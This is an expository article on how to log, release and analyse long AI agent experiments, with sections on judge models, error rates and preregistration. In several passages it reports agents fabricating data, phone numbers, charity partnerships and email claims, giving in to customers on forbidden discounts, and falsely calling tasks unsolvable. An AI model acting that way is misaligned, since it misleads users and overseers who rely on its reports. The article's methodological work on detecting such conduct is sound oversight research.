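| **Sub-agents** | Their instructions, full logs and replies | Which agent made the mistake? |
| **People** | Every human message, approval and repair | Whose idea was it? |
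| **Outside events** | Emails, deliveries, outages and copies of important web pages | Did the agent improve, or did its surroundings change? |
| **Cost and time** | Token counts by type, prices and timestamps | How long did each step take, and what did it cost? |

Missing identifiers can confuse even readers who know an experiment well. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for examining long runs and demonstrates it on one of the shadow evaluations, in which an agent had to build an accuracy alarm for tabular models. The paper gives the model as Claude Opus 4.7 and reports 57 messages from the human operator, while Kirgis and colleagues give it as Opus 4.8 and report three interventions. The agent's paper has 46 references in one account and 36 in the other, though both give 69 for the human researchers' paper.

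Pilditch and colleagues may have analysed a trial run, since the team tried several models before choosing Opus 4.8, or one of the accounts may contain an error. This matters because many of the 57 messages helped the agent get permissions for its tools, and each new permission counts as an intervention. A run number in both papers would have shown whether they describe the same run.

Instructions should be recorded and released with the same care. Binksmith reports that the AI Village's Gemini agents get extra rules, including one to look up a button's coordinates before clicking on it. Someone who saw only the agents' actions might credit the model with a habit that the organisers had prescribed.

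The Village also shows why old versions of an agent's memory are worth keeping. Every 40 actions, the software prompts each agent to write notes on what to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. Binksmith writes that an agent sometimes leaves its Twitter account out of the notes and never tweets again. Comparing two successive versions would reveal that the agent had forgotten the account, when to an outsider it seems to have lost interest.

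Compactions can have a similar effect on instructions. Both agents in the shadow evaluations exceeded a nine-page limit, and Kirgis and colleagues attribute such lapses partly to compaction. If the log includes the text that survived each compaction, a reader can check whether the limit was still in the agent's context when it started a tenth page. The log should also record restarts, because the agent lost some of its context each time. A fault in the scaffold forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other.

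Sub-agents can produce most of the text in a run, so a log of the main agent alone can leave most of it out. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, the main agent started sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of about 13 million tokens.

### Log formats and their gaps

Inspect, a free evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, saves settings, prompts, model calls, tool calls and token counts in one structured file. It also marks compactions and records when a person approves or rejects a tool call. OpenClaw's logs need more preparation because researchers export them with a separate program as a series of text records, and later exports repeat earlier ones. Pilditch and colleagues had to write an importer that removes the duplicates and pieces together what each sub-agent did.

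Companies that run agents commercially often use tracing products such as LangSmith and Langfuse, which help developers find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open system for monitoring software, is the nearest thing to a common standard. It has conventions for recording an agent's model calls, tool calls and token use, but recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, partly because the text may be private. Without that text, researchers can still use a log to find a slow server, but not to find out why an agent gave a customer a discount.

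Even a careful log in any of these formats will have gaps. Some AI companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the log can't contain the original. A summary may leave out the sentence in which an agent considers making something up. The 64 intentional fabrications Tekofsky reports come from such summaries, so that number could well be an undercount.

The log also omits any part of the outside world that the agent didn't look at. If a shop agent pays $30 for a case of drinks, the log contains that price but not the $20 offer on a website the agent never opened. A team can fill part of this gap with a script that saves competitors' prices and platform rules every day. In a physical shop, somebody also has to record deliveries and count the stock.

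Exchanges between agents are harder to reconstruct. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 records of one agent session opening a file that another had written, and could not determine the likely purpose of 558 of them. They recommend also recording what each agent received when it opened a file, which version of the file it was, and what each sub-agent sent back. Without these records, a reader may know that an agent opened a review of its work but not whether it used any of the advice.

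If a log shows no tool errors, the run may have had none, or the scaffold may not have recorded them. The log format should therefore have separate entries for "none" and "not recorded" rather than allow empty fields.

### Watching a run as it happens

A log can also help prevent harm if someone reads it during the run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags anything unusual. They checked their App Store agent every day, mainly to catch silent stalls, but did not notice the invented phone number until later. In the AI Village, the organisers discovered the agents' mass emails only after dozens had reached real people. They intervened sooner during the agents' experiment on human participants, to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics approval.

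Any action that follows an alarm is an intervention, and the team has to record it. Binksmith says the Village's organisers typically send one to four steering messages a week, but that count understates their influence, because they also change what an agent does each time they refuse its request to contact a stranger. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and pauses the agent each time, it will needlessly interrupt the agent about 50 times in 5,000 harmless actions. The team should also save the alarms nobody acted on, since readers need them to judge how well the monitor worked.

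### What four projects released

| Project | Available to outsiders | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| CRUX #1 | Full logs | No stated exceptions |
| Shadow evaluations | Expert reviews, survey answers, and the log of the run on personality traits | The log and the agent's paper from the accuracy-alarm run |
| AI Village | Public replays, chat, memories and reasoning; a much larger dataset on request | Exact prompts, scaffold code, some screenshots |
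| Project Vend | Two narrative reports with charts and selected conversations | The full log |

The CRUX #1 release is the most useful for checking a report, because the team logged every action, the reasoning traces and the screenshots. By contrast, nobody outside Project Vend can check the number of discounts or find out how often the two agents chatted all night.

Kirgis and colleagues withheld one log for a good reason: the human researchers' paper wasn't public yet. However, they announce the release of logs without qualification in the abstract and mention the exception only in a footnote. Until that log is available, readers can check only half of the main experiment.

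The AI Village has by far the largest release of the four. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* covers more than a year of activity by 31 agents. It contains about 1.14 million computer-use turns (single steps, such as a click), 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs total about 2.5 billion tokens, but they come from benchmark runs rather than months of continuous activity.

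Anyone who wants the Village dataset has to describe their project, and AI Digest reviews each request by hand. Users must agree not to identify individuals and not to train AI systems on the data without written permission. They must also cite the source and tell AI Digest about publications.

The dataset includes a dated list of scaffold changes, which helps researchers tell a change in an agent's behaviour from a change in its software. It also includes screenshots, which let them check an agent's account of what it did. AI Digest advises researchers to treat such accounts as claims.

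The dataset also includes about 800 summaries written by language models, but these models had no access to the contents of the agents' computer sessions. This probably explains some of the errors in the Village's public histories. AI Digest updates the data roughly every week, so researchers should state when they downloaded it, because totals from different downloads may not match.

### Reasons to keep logs private

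Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing logs. A shop's customers may have discussed their health or complained about their boss, and people who received an agent's email never agreed to take part in research. A team can remove names and addresses, but automatic redaction is rarely complete. If a log contains 500 private details and the software has a 99% chance of catching each one, about five will remain, and the chance of catching all 500 is under 1%.

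Removing names may also do little to hide people's identities in a small office, where colleagues will know who repeatedly ordered an unusual item such as tungsten cubes. It is safer to publish the totals and give the conversations only to researchers who sign an agreement. The AI Village combines redaction with controlled access. It hides some screenshots that contain personal information but leaves most text unchanged, so the privacy of people who wrote to the agents depends largely on researchers keeping their promise not to identify anyone.

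Passwords and access keys are easier to deal with, because a team can cancel them before publication. They are still worth redacting, but a cancelled key does no harm if the team misses it. The team should also check files that the agent published itself. In one of the shadow evaluations, the agent saved an access token in its code repository, which was meant for release.

Companies may also want to protect supplier prices, customer lists or the design of their scaffold. Delaying release solves part of this problem, since last year's wholesale price of soft drinks is seldom sensitive. For information that stays sensitive, the company can let an independent auditor read the entire log and check specific claims, such as an 80% fall in discounts. The audit adds little to the company's own account unless the auditor is free to choose what to check and to publish unfavourable results.

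The accuracy-alarm evaluation is an example of limited access without full independence. Kirgis and colleagues gave Pilditch and colleagues data from it, but *Transect* shares three of its four authors with the original study.

When a team delays release, readers may suspect that it will edit the log in the meantime. The team can rule this out by publishing a *hash* of each day's log that same evening. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone who later receives the log can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing has changed. They can't confirm that the log was complete to begin with, so daily hashes are more convincing than a single hash at the end, when the team already knows the result.

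Redaction complicates this, because removing a customer's name also changes the hash. If the team hashes each message separately, readers can still verify the messages it leaves intact. It should add a long random string to each message before hashing it. Otherwise someone could recover a message that consists only of a ten-digit phone number by hashing all ten billion possibilities, which takes a modern graphics card less than a minute.

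The last objection is that developers may train future models on the logs. A model trained on a log of an earlier agent completing Apple's forms may succeed by remembering the answers, and a model trained on Claudius's conversations might learn its bad habits. AI Digest's ban on training covers people who request the dataset, but anyone can read the Village's chat on its website without agreeing to it. A team that plans to repeat an experiment can delay publishing the first log until the repeat is over. It can also put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers who are willing to exclude the logs from training can identify them.

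A future agent might see a published log in training or find it on the web during its own run. A web visit is easier to detect because the new log will list the pages the agent opened, so withholding logs is more useful for preventing exposure in training. For most field experiments, that protection doesn't justify losing outside checks, since a new shop would have different customers, stock and prices anyway.

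### Checking an analysis without repeating the run

The people who ran an experiment rarely have time to find everything in its log. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the shadow evaluations spent over a hundred hours on their log, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that their analysis of CRUX #1 may have missed notable behaviour. Other researchers can look for different things. Pilditch and colleagues, for example, checked the references in the agent's paper on the accuracy alarm against three public databases. They could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but the difference is large enough to justify checking each one by hand.

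Outsiders can also recalculate a team's figures, apply a stricter definition of cheating or look for evidence against the team's explanation. They can't repeat the run, because the log records only the choices the agent made and the responses it received. With the full log of Project Vend, someone could find out whether customers had stopped asking for discounts before the CEO agent arrived, but not how those customers would have reacted if the CEO had refused every request.

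## How can very long logs be analysed reliably?

One person would need about 650 hours to read the 13 million tokens from the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Skipping the sub-agents' output would cut that to about 70 hours but leave out most of the work. Kapoor and colleagues mention runs with hundreds of millions of tokens.

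Reading logs can still be worth the effort. In CRUX #1, it revealed the invented phone number and the fall in the agent's running cost. A simple program could have found the fall in cost from timestamps and token counts. The phone number was harder to find because it was one entry in ten days of activity. A program could have caught it too, since the number was reserved for fictional use, but only if someone had thought to look for fake phone numbers. Some open-ended reading is always necessary because a search finds only the kinds of problems that someone has already thought of.

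### From a question to a coding scheme

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers define their purpose, assemble the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it, and only then use the results. A *scanner* is any automatic method of finding patterns in logs, from a keyword search to a *judge model* (a language model that labels or grades another agent's behaviour).

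The purpose of a log analysis determines which errors matter most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* explains that someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should mainly worry about missing it, because people can easily check a few false alarms. Someone estimating a rate, such as how often customers talk a shop agent into breaking its rules, has to worry about both missed cases and false alarms.

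The team then chooses a *unit of analysis*, the piece of log that receives one label. If a customer asks for a forbidden discount six times and gets it on the sixth, the agent's failure rate is one in six when counted by message but 100% when counted by conversation. Conversations are the better unit here, because the shop loses the money however often the agent refused first. Dubois and colleagues also labelled whole transcripts when they studied agents that refused cybersecurity tasks, because some agents refused at first and complied later.

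The next step is a *coding scheme*, a fixed set of categories with definitions. The scheme below adapts a rubric that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* used to study simulated airline agents.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Gave in** | A rule forbids the request, the customer presses for it, and the agent then grants or promises it |
| **Held firm** | A rule forbids the request, the customer presses for it, and the agent refuses or asks staff |
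| **Own mistake** | The agent breaks a rule without any pressure from the customer |
| **No conflict** | No rule forbids what the customer wants, and the agent breaks none |
| **Unclear** | Anything else, with a note explaining why |

Distinguishing between giving in and making a mistake is useful because they need different remedies. It can also reveal differences between agents with similar benchmark scores. On the airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were similarly likely to succeed in all five attempts, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the rules about four times as often. The comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

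Testing the scheme on a sample of the log usually exposes gaps in it. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding deliberately chosen entries to a random sample, such as very long transcripts, tool errors and suspiciously quick successes. In their pilot, they searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that many refusals contained none of them. They later noticed that some agents abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable, so they added this to their definition of an indirect refusal.

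### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Before a model applies the labelling scheme, two people should use it to label the same entries without seeing each other's answers. If they can't agree, the definitions are probably too vague for a model as well.

The share of entries on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

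κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two teams independently checked the airline benchmark's 50 tasks for faults such as a wrong answer key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* judged 25 tasks faulty, and a team at Amazon judged 24. Both flagged 20 tasks and neither flagged 21, so they agreed on 41 out of 50, or 82%. By chance, they would both flag a task 0.50 × 0.48 of the time and both pass it 0.50 × 0.52 of the time, for a total of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. That is reasonable agreement, but the teams still disagreed about nearly one task in five, even with a written policy and an answer key for each task.

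Kappa is especially useful when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 messages and each marks ten as deceptive, with only five in common. They agree on 99% of the messages because nearly all are obviously harmless. Kappa is only 0.49, which better reflects how little they agree about deception.

When agreement is low, the coders should discuss the entries they labelled differently, rewrite the definitions and label new entries. If they relabel the old ones, they may agree only because they remember the discussion. Some disagreements will persist because the behaviour is ambiguous. The team can then ask a third person to decide, or report the result under both readings.

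### Handing the work to a judge model

A judge model can apply the scheme to far more text than people can read, but it makes some odd mistakes. Dubois and colleagues found that their judge sometimes tried to continue the cybersecurity task instead of grading it. They recommend clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends, asking for an explanation before the label, and requiring the judge to cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Long logs need to be split, because models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text.

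The team then compares the judge's labels with human labels on entries that nobody used to develop the scheme. Two particularly informative measures are *precision*, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and *recall* (also called sensitivity), the share of real cases that the judge finds.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 as faulty, with a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%. Both judges found nearly all the faults that the researchers found, but roughly a third of their flags were on tasks that the researchers did not consider faulty. The researchers checked the tasks after they had obtained an initial set of automatic flags, so their labels were not fully independent, and blind human labels might have agreed less with the judges.

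Dubois and colleagues report a much better result for refusals. Their judge only had to decide whether the agent had refused, and on 400 samples it scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This probably overstates the judge's accuracy slightly. A single researcher supplied the human labels, and the team changed a definition after seeing the validation results, then retested the judge on the same set. The paper also names GPT-5 as the judge but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4, and a validation result applies only to the model that produced it. Still, a very high score is believable because an outright refusal is easy to recognise, though it would be unwise to expect the same for deception.

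Judge models also need to be evaluated, so using them could be seen as only moving the problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that a model that performs poorly as an agent can still be a good judge, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is convincing for clearly defined behaviour, such as granting a forbidden refund. It is less convincing for judgements about whether an agent was reasoning well, where people also disagree.

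Once the judge is good enough, the team freezes the scheme, the prompt and the model version, and runs the judge on the whole log. If any of the three changes, the team has to validate the judge again.

### Why most flags for rare behaviour are wrong

A judge that performs well in validation can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of the entries in a log are deceptive, and the judge catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of honest entries (its specificity). It would raise about 11 false alarms for every deceptive entry it caught.

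| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are correct. A team that counted every flag as a case of deception would report that 1.1% of entries were deceptive, 11 times the true rate.

Validation on a balanced sample hides this problem. If half the validation entries are deceptive, the same judge has a precision of 99%, because there are far fewer honest entries to flag by mistake. A team should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on the balanced sample, then use them to calculate the expected precision at the rate of deceptive entries in the real log.

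If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the observed rate of flags. Flags come from real cases that the judge catches and honest entries that it wrongly marks. With a true rate *p*, the observed rate *q* is therefore:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which returns the true rate of 0.1%.

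Correcting the rate of a rare behaviour requires a very precise estimate of the judge's specificity. Suppose the team tested the judge on 1,000 honest entries and it wrongly flagged ten. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the corrected rate of deception goes from zero to nearly 0.7%, so the team has learned little about how common deception is. The correction is much more useful for common behaviour. If the same judge flagged 25% of entries, the corrected rate would be between 26% and 27%, ignoring uncertainty about its sensitivity.

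When the behaviour is rare, it is usually better for people to read every flagged entry. At two minutes each, 1,089 flagged entries take about 36 hours, while all 100,000 entries would take over 3,300. Reading the flagged entries removes the false alarms but does not find the ten missed cases.

Measuring sensitivity is harder because it requires known cases. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases, and if 0.1% of entries are cases, a random sample would need about 140,000 entries to contain that many. Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broad scanner to collect possible cases for people to check, or adding synthetic ones. Both methods can overstate the judge's sensitivity, because the scanner may miss the same subtle cases as the judge, and synthetic lies may be easier to spot than real ones.

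### The AI Village's search for deception

The AI Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Tekofsky explains that they began the review after o3 repeatedly invented placeholder data and Claude agents made up partnerships with charities. In those cases, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

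Tekofsky doesn't say whether people or a judge model read the summaries, what written definition they used, or whether anyone checked the cases against the agents' screenshots. The definition requires the agent to have carried out its plan, so the review must have included some evidence of what happened afterwards.

The total is so small that people or a stricter second check probably discarded most of the judge's initial flags. A judge with 99% specificity would have wrongly flagged about 1,090 of the 109,000 summaries. Even if all 64 flags were false, a judge would need a specificity above 99.9% to produce so few. If the flags were filtered this way, the 64 cases may well be genuine, and the main uncertainty is how many the review missed.

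A check of the unflagged summaries would have to be large. If someone read a random sample of 1,000 and found no further cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate would be 0.3%, or about 325 missed cases, five times as many as the review found. Lowering the limit to 64 missed cases would require reading about 5,100 summaries with no new cases among them.

The count also leaves out false statements made without a stated intention to deceive, which were evidently common. More than half of the agents' roughly 300 attempted emails contained fabricated claims. These emails alone outnumber the 64 cases in the review by more than two to one, although one stated plan could cover several emails. An agent can also deceive without stating the intention in its reasoning, so the 64 cases are a very poor measure of how often the Village's agents misled people.

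Many of the 109,000 summaries presumably cover routine steps, such as clicking a button, when the agent had nothing to lie about. The rate would be more meaningful as a share of the times an agent reported its results or made a factual claim to someone.

A second review could start from the false claims instead of the reasoning. Researchers could take a random sample of the agents' emails and progress reports, check each claim against the log, and read the reasoning that preceded each false one. This would show how often the claims were false and what share of the false ones followed a stated intention to deceive. Researchers could then check how many of these cases the original review caught.

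### What Transect does

Several free tools support this work. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets users explore a collection of logs interactively with language models and develop rubrics as they go. The researchers used it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the airline tasks. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, is a programming library for writing scanners, running them on many logs and comparing the results with human labels. Dubois and colleagues used it to study refusals.

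The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs presented Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, in October 2026. It places a run's events on one timeline, numbered by the agent's outputs. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use, human messages and context compactions, without using a model. Others use a judge model to label the agent's activities with categories that the researchers define in a reusable file. The resulting report links each label to the passage it describes, so readers can check surprising labels in the original log.

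Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs in the accuracy-alarm evaluation as one of ten research activities or "other". They also gave it up to three outputs on either side of the one it was labelling. It labelled 56 outputs as reflecting on progress, 27 as interpreting evidence and only two as hypothesising. In a separate analysis of token use, reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three-quarters of the 14.5 million tokens (new input plus output), while devising solutions took about 22,000, or 0.15%.

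These figures may undercount new ideas, because each output received only one main label and an idea in the middle of a debugging session would count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the agent hardly tried to think of new ideas, even though the figures suggest it. After reading the logs of the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues reported that the agents tried several research directions before giving up the most ambitious within ten hours. The two accounts are compatible if the agent had its ideas quickly and spent little time developing them. In that case, the labels measure how the agent divided its work but are a poor measure of how many ideas it had.

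Pilditch and colleagues ran the judge five times on every output and got the same label all five times for 474 of the 580, or 82%. They stress that this agreement does not establish validity. If a definition leads the judge to label new ideas as reflection, it may make the same mistake in all five runs. They report no independent human labels for this run, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown. Transect displays a warning when average agreement between repeats falls below 80%, but also when it exceeds 95%.

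Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 29 tasks in common, and the human researchers had found no fault in at least six of them. If the models' false alarms had been unrelated, they would have shared about four. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but agreement between the two models didn't guarantee that a flag was correct.

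Timelines can also suggest connections that aren't there. In the Transect case, the agent began a new phase of work within ten steps of 28 of the 57 messages from its human operator. This count gives no reason to think that the messages prompted the new phases, and Pilditch and colleagues don't claim that they did. The judge divided the run into 129 phases, so a new one began about every 4.5 outputs. If the phase changes had been scattered at random, one would have followed about 92% of messages within ten steps. The actual share was 49%, probably because many of the messages came during a long stretch of setup work.

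### Whether a finding survives other choices

Analysts can choose the judge, the definitions, the unit of analysis and which parts of the log to include. With three reasonable options for each of the first three choices, there are already 27 possible analyses. Someone who tries several and reports only the most interesting can mislead readers without falsifying anything.

If a user doesn't specify which attempt at a task to analyse, the Transect software defaults to the earliest successful one. This is convenient for exploring how an agent succeeded, but it would bias a study of how often agents make mistakes.

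One safeguard is to run all the reasonable analyses and report the range. In the airline benchmark, the Amazon team counted 24 tasks as faulty, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* counted 25, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted 33 and GPT-5 counted 35. All four counts support the conclusion that about half the tasks or more were faulty, but a more exact figure depends on who judged them.

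The same researchers' main result is that removing 25 faulty tasks raised the agents' average rate of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The rate on the removed tasks was therefore only about 1.6%. Agents would fail tasks with wrong answer keys anyway, but the researchers had also looked for faults mainly in tasks that agents failed, and removing difficult tasks raises the average even if nothing is wrong with them. They identified a specific fault in each removed task, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A useful further check would be to search just as hard for faults in tasks that the agents passed, where a lenient answer key could have inflated their scores.

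To test whether a judge relies too much on the names of categories, Transect replaces names such as "hypothesising" with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If many labels change, the judge may have been responding to the ordinary meanings of the names instead of the researchers' definitions. Analysts can also remove one piece of background information from the prompt, or use a judge from another developer. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour the output of similar models, so changing the judge is particularly useful when the original judge and the agent come from the same developer.

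To interpret such tests, the analyst needs to know how much the labels vary when nothing changes. If 10% of labels differ between two identical runs of the judge, a 12% difference after renaming the categories is little evidence that the names matter. Each repeat also has to run the judge again. Transect stores the judge's earlier answers to save money, so a second run can return exactly the same labels just by reusing them.

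A judge's errors can also hide a real difference between two periods if its error rates change between them. Suppose a shop agent gives in to 20% of pushy customers before a change of prompt and 10% after it. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both periods would report 22% and 13.5%, which understates the improvement but gets the direction right. If the new prompt also made the agent more polite, and the judge began to mistake polite refusals for concessions, its specificity might fall to 85%. It would then report 22.5% after the change, and the results would no longer show the improvement. The team should therefore validate the judge separately on each period, model or setup that it compares.

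## Can these experiments be planned and registered in advance?

Analysts with many reasonable ways to read a log can usually find one that gives an interesting result, so one remedy is to choose the analysis before the run starts. In *preregistration*, researchers publish a dated statement of their questions, measures and analyses before they see any data. A *pre-analysis plan* is more detailed and may specify the exact calculation, the treatment of missing data and the reasons for excluding a customer. In a *registered report*, a journal has the plan reviewed and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. *Registered Reports* describes a collection of psychology replication studies in which the researchers then reported the planned analysis, disclosed any deviations and labelled additional analyses as exploratory.

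An *exploratory* analysis looks for patterns, while a *confirmatory* analysis tests a claim that the team fixed beforehand. A team can't independently test a pattern on the same data that suggested it. If a team makes ten independent comparisons of a shop's profits, such as weekdays against weekends, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Naming one comparison in advance keeps the risk at 5%.

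Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much choice researchers can have in designing and analysing an experiment. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her scale, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have selected versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. The study doesn't show how often researchers do this, and some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between models.

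Vaccaro also defends preregistration against economists who call it pointless when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that such experiments are the easiest to repeat until one works. Field experiments are harder to repeat, since few teams could secretly run an eight-week shop forty times. But reanalysing a log takes little effort, so a field experiment's plan should be strictest about the analysis.

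### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

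Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the earlier rate, which is consistent with earlier researchers having chosen their outcomes after seeing the results, but doesn't prove it.

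The comparison can't establish that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration coincides exactly with the later period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, as when a new model and new tools are installed in the same week. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the fall.

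The study's tables show that 18 of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many probably registered after they had begun to collect data, so the study is better evidence about declaring an outcome before publication than about planning before a trial starts.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. However, researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, and those who chose registered reports may have tested less likely hypotheses, including earlier findings they already doubted. A registered report also combines a fixed plan, early review and a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show how much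 each contributes.

The evidence for preregistration without early review is weaker. When psychologists matched 193 such studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the unregistered ones had positive results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, while 57% added one. Readers can detect such changes only by comparing the plan with the article.

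### Registered plans in AI

Researchers proposed preregistering AI research several years ago. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, wrote questions for preregistering natural language processing studies and argued for registered reports. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. But *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues still did not require preregistration.

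Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain why testing a model on unseen data doesn't remove the need for a plan. A model that predicts whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts reach ten. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish the version that sounds better. In their template, researchers therefore register the problem and measures before training a model, and register again before the final test.

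Some recent experiments with AI have been registered in advance. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) registered all three of their studies of competition between people and AI in an experimental market. The first recruited 296 people online in July 2026 and automatically excluded anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong. That rule removed 9.7% of potential participants, so researchers should set rules like it in advance.

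*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) is the closest precedent for an open-ended agent experiment. In each run, an agent chose its own research question about a societal problem, carried out the study and had 12 hours to draft a paper. Fujimura disclosed 13 development runs, froze the system after a pilot and registered four further runs. He reported every run, and all of them produced a revised paper whose numbers another agent could recompute. But the agents worked on a laptop with online data and did not deal with customers or other members of the public.

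The word "preregistered" in an abstract does not always mean that the registration is final. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a stronger judge model could stop an agent from mistaking activity for progress. They call the hypothesis preregistered in the abstract, but in the draft they leave the final freeze of the registration to later work. They also observed a real deployment for six weeks, which they present only as motivation for the controlled tests.

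No open-ended agent experiment among real customers or the general public appears to have had a registered plan. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for such studies, including dry runs and a clear statement of what a success would show, but they do not recommend registration.

### What CRUX #1 planned

CRUX #1 had some of the main parts of a plan, because Kapoor and colleagues ranked publication of the app as the primary measure and the number of interventions as the secondary one. They told the agent about the secondary measure, so the released log should contain dated evidence that they chose it before the result. A public plan would have provided the same evidence for the primary measure and could also have specified whether a scaffold crash counted against the agent.

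The team stopped its two dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so it couldn't rehearse the long and costly wait for a decision. A shop's dry run should therefore include slow periods, such as a weekend without sales or a late delivery, as well as busy ones.

Dry runs can also improve the plan. Two staff members can independently classify the same interventions to find unclear rules, and the team can check that the log contains everything needed to calculate profit. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to disclose this testing, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Fixing a faulty payment link after a dry run is harmless, but choosing the only one of fifteen prompts that made a profit could make the agent look better than it is, because some of that prompt's success may have been luck.

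### A one-page plan for the agent shop

The plan below is for the eight-week office shop and keeps the earlier definition of trading profit. It uses several offices because the hypothesis is about agent-run shops in general.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| **Hypothesis** | Over 56 days, agent-run office shops make a higher average trading profit than self-service fridges with fixed prices. |
| **Number of runs** | Ten pairs of similar offices. A coin toss decides which office in each pair gets an agent and which gets a fridge. All 20 open on the same day, and every agent starts with an empty memory. |
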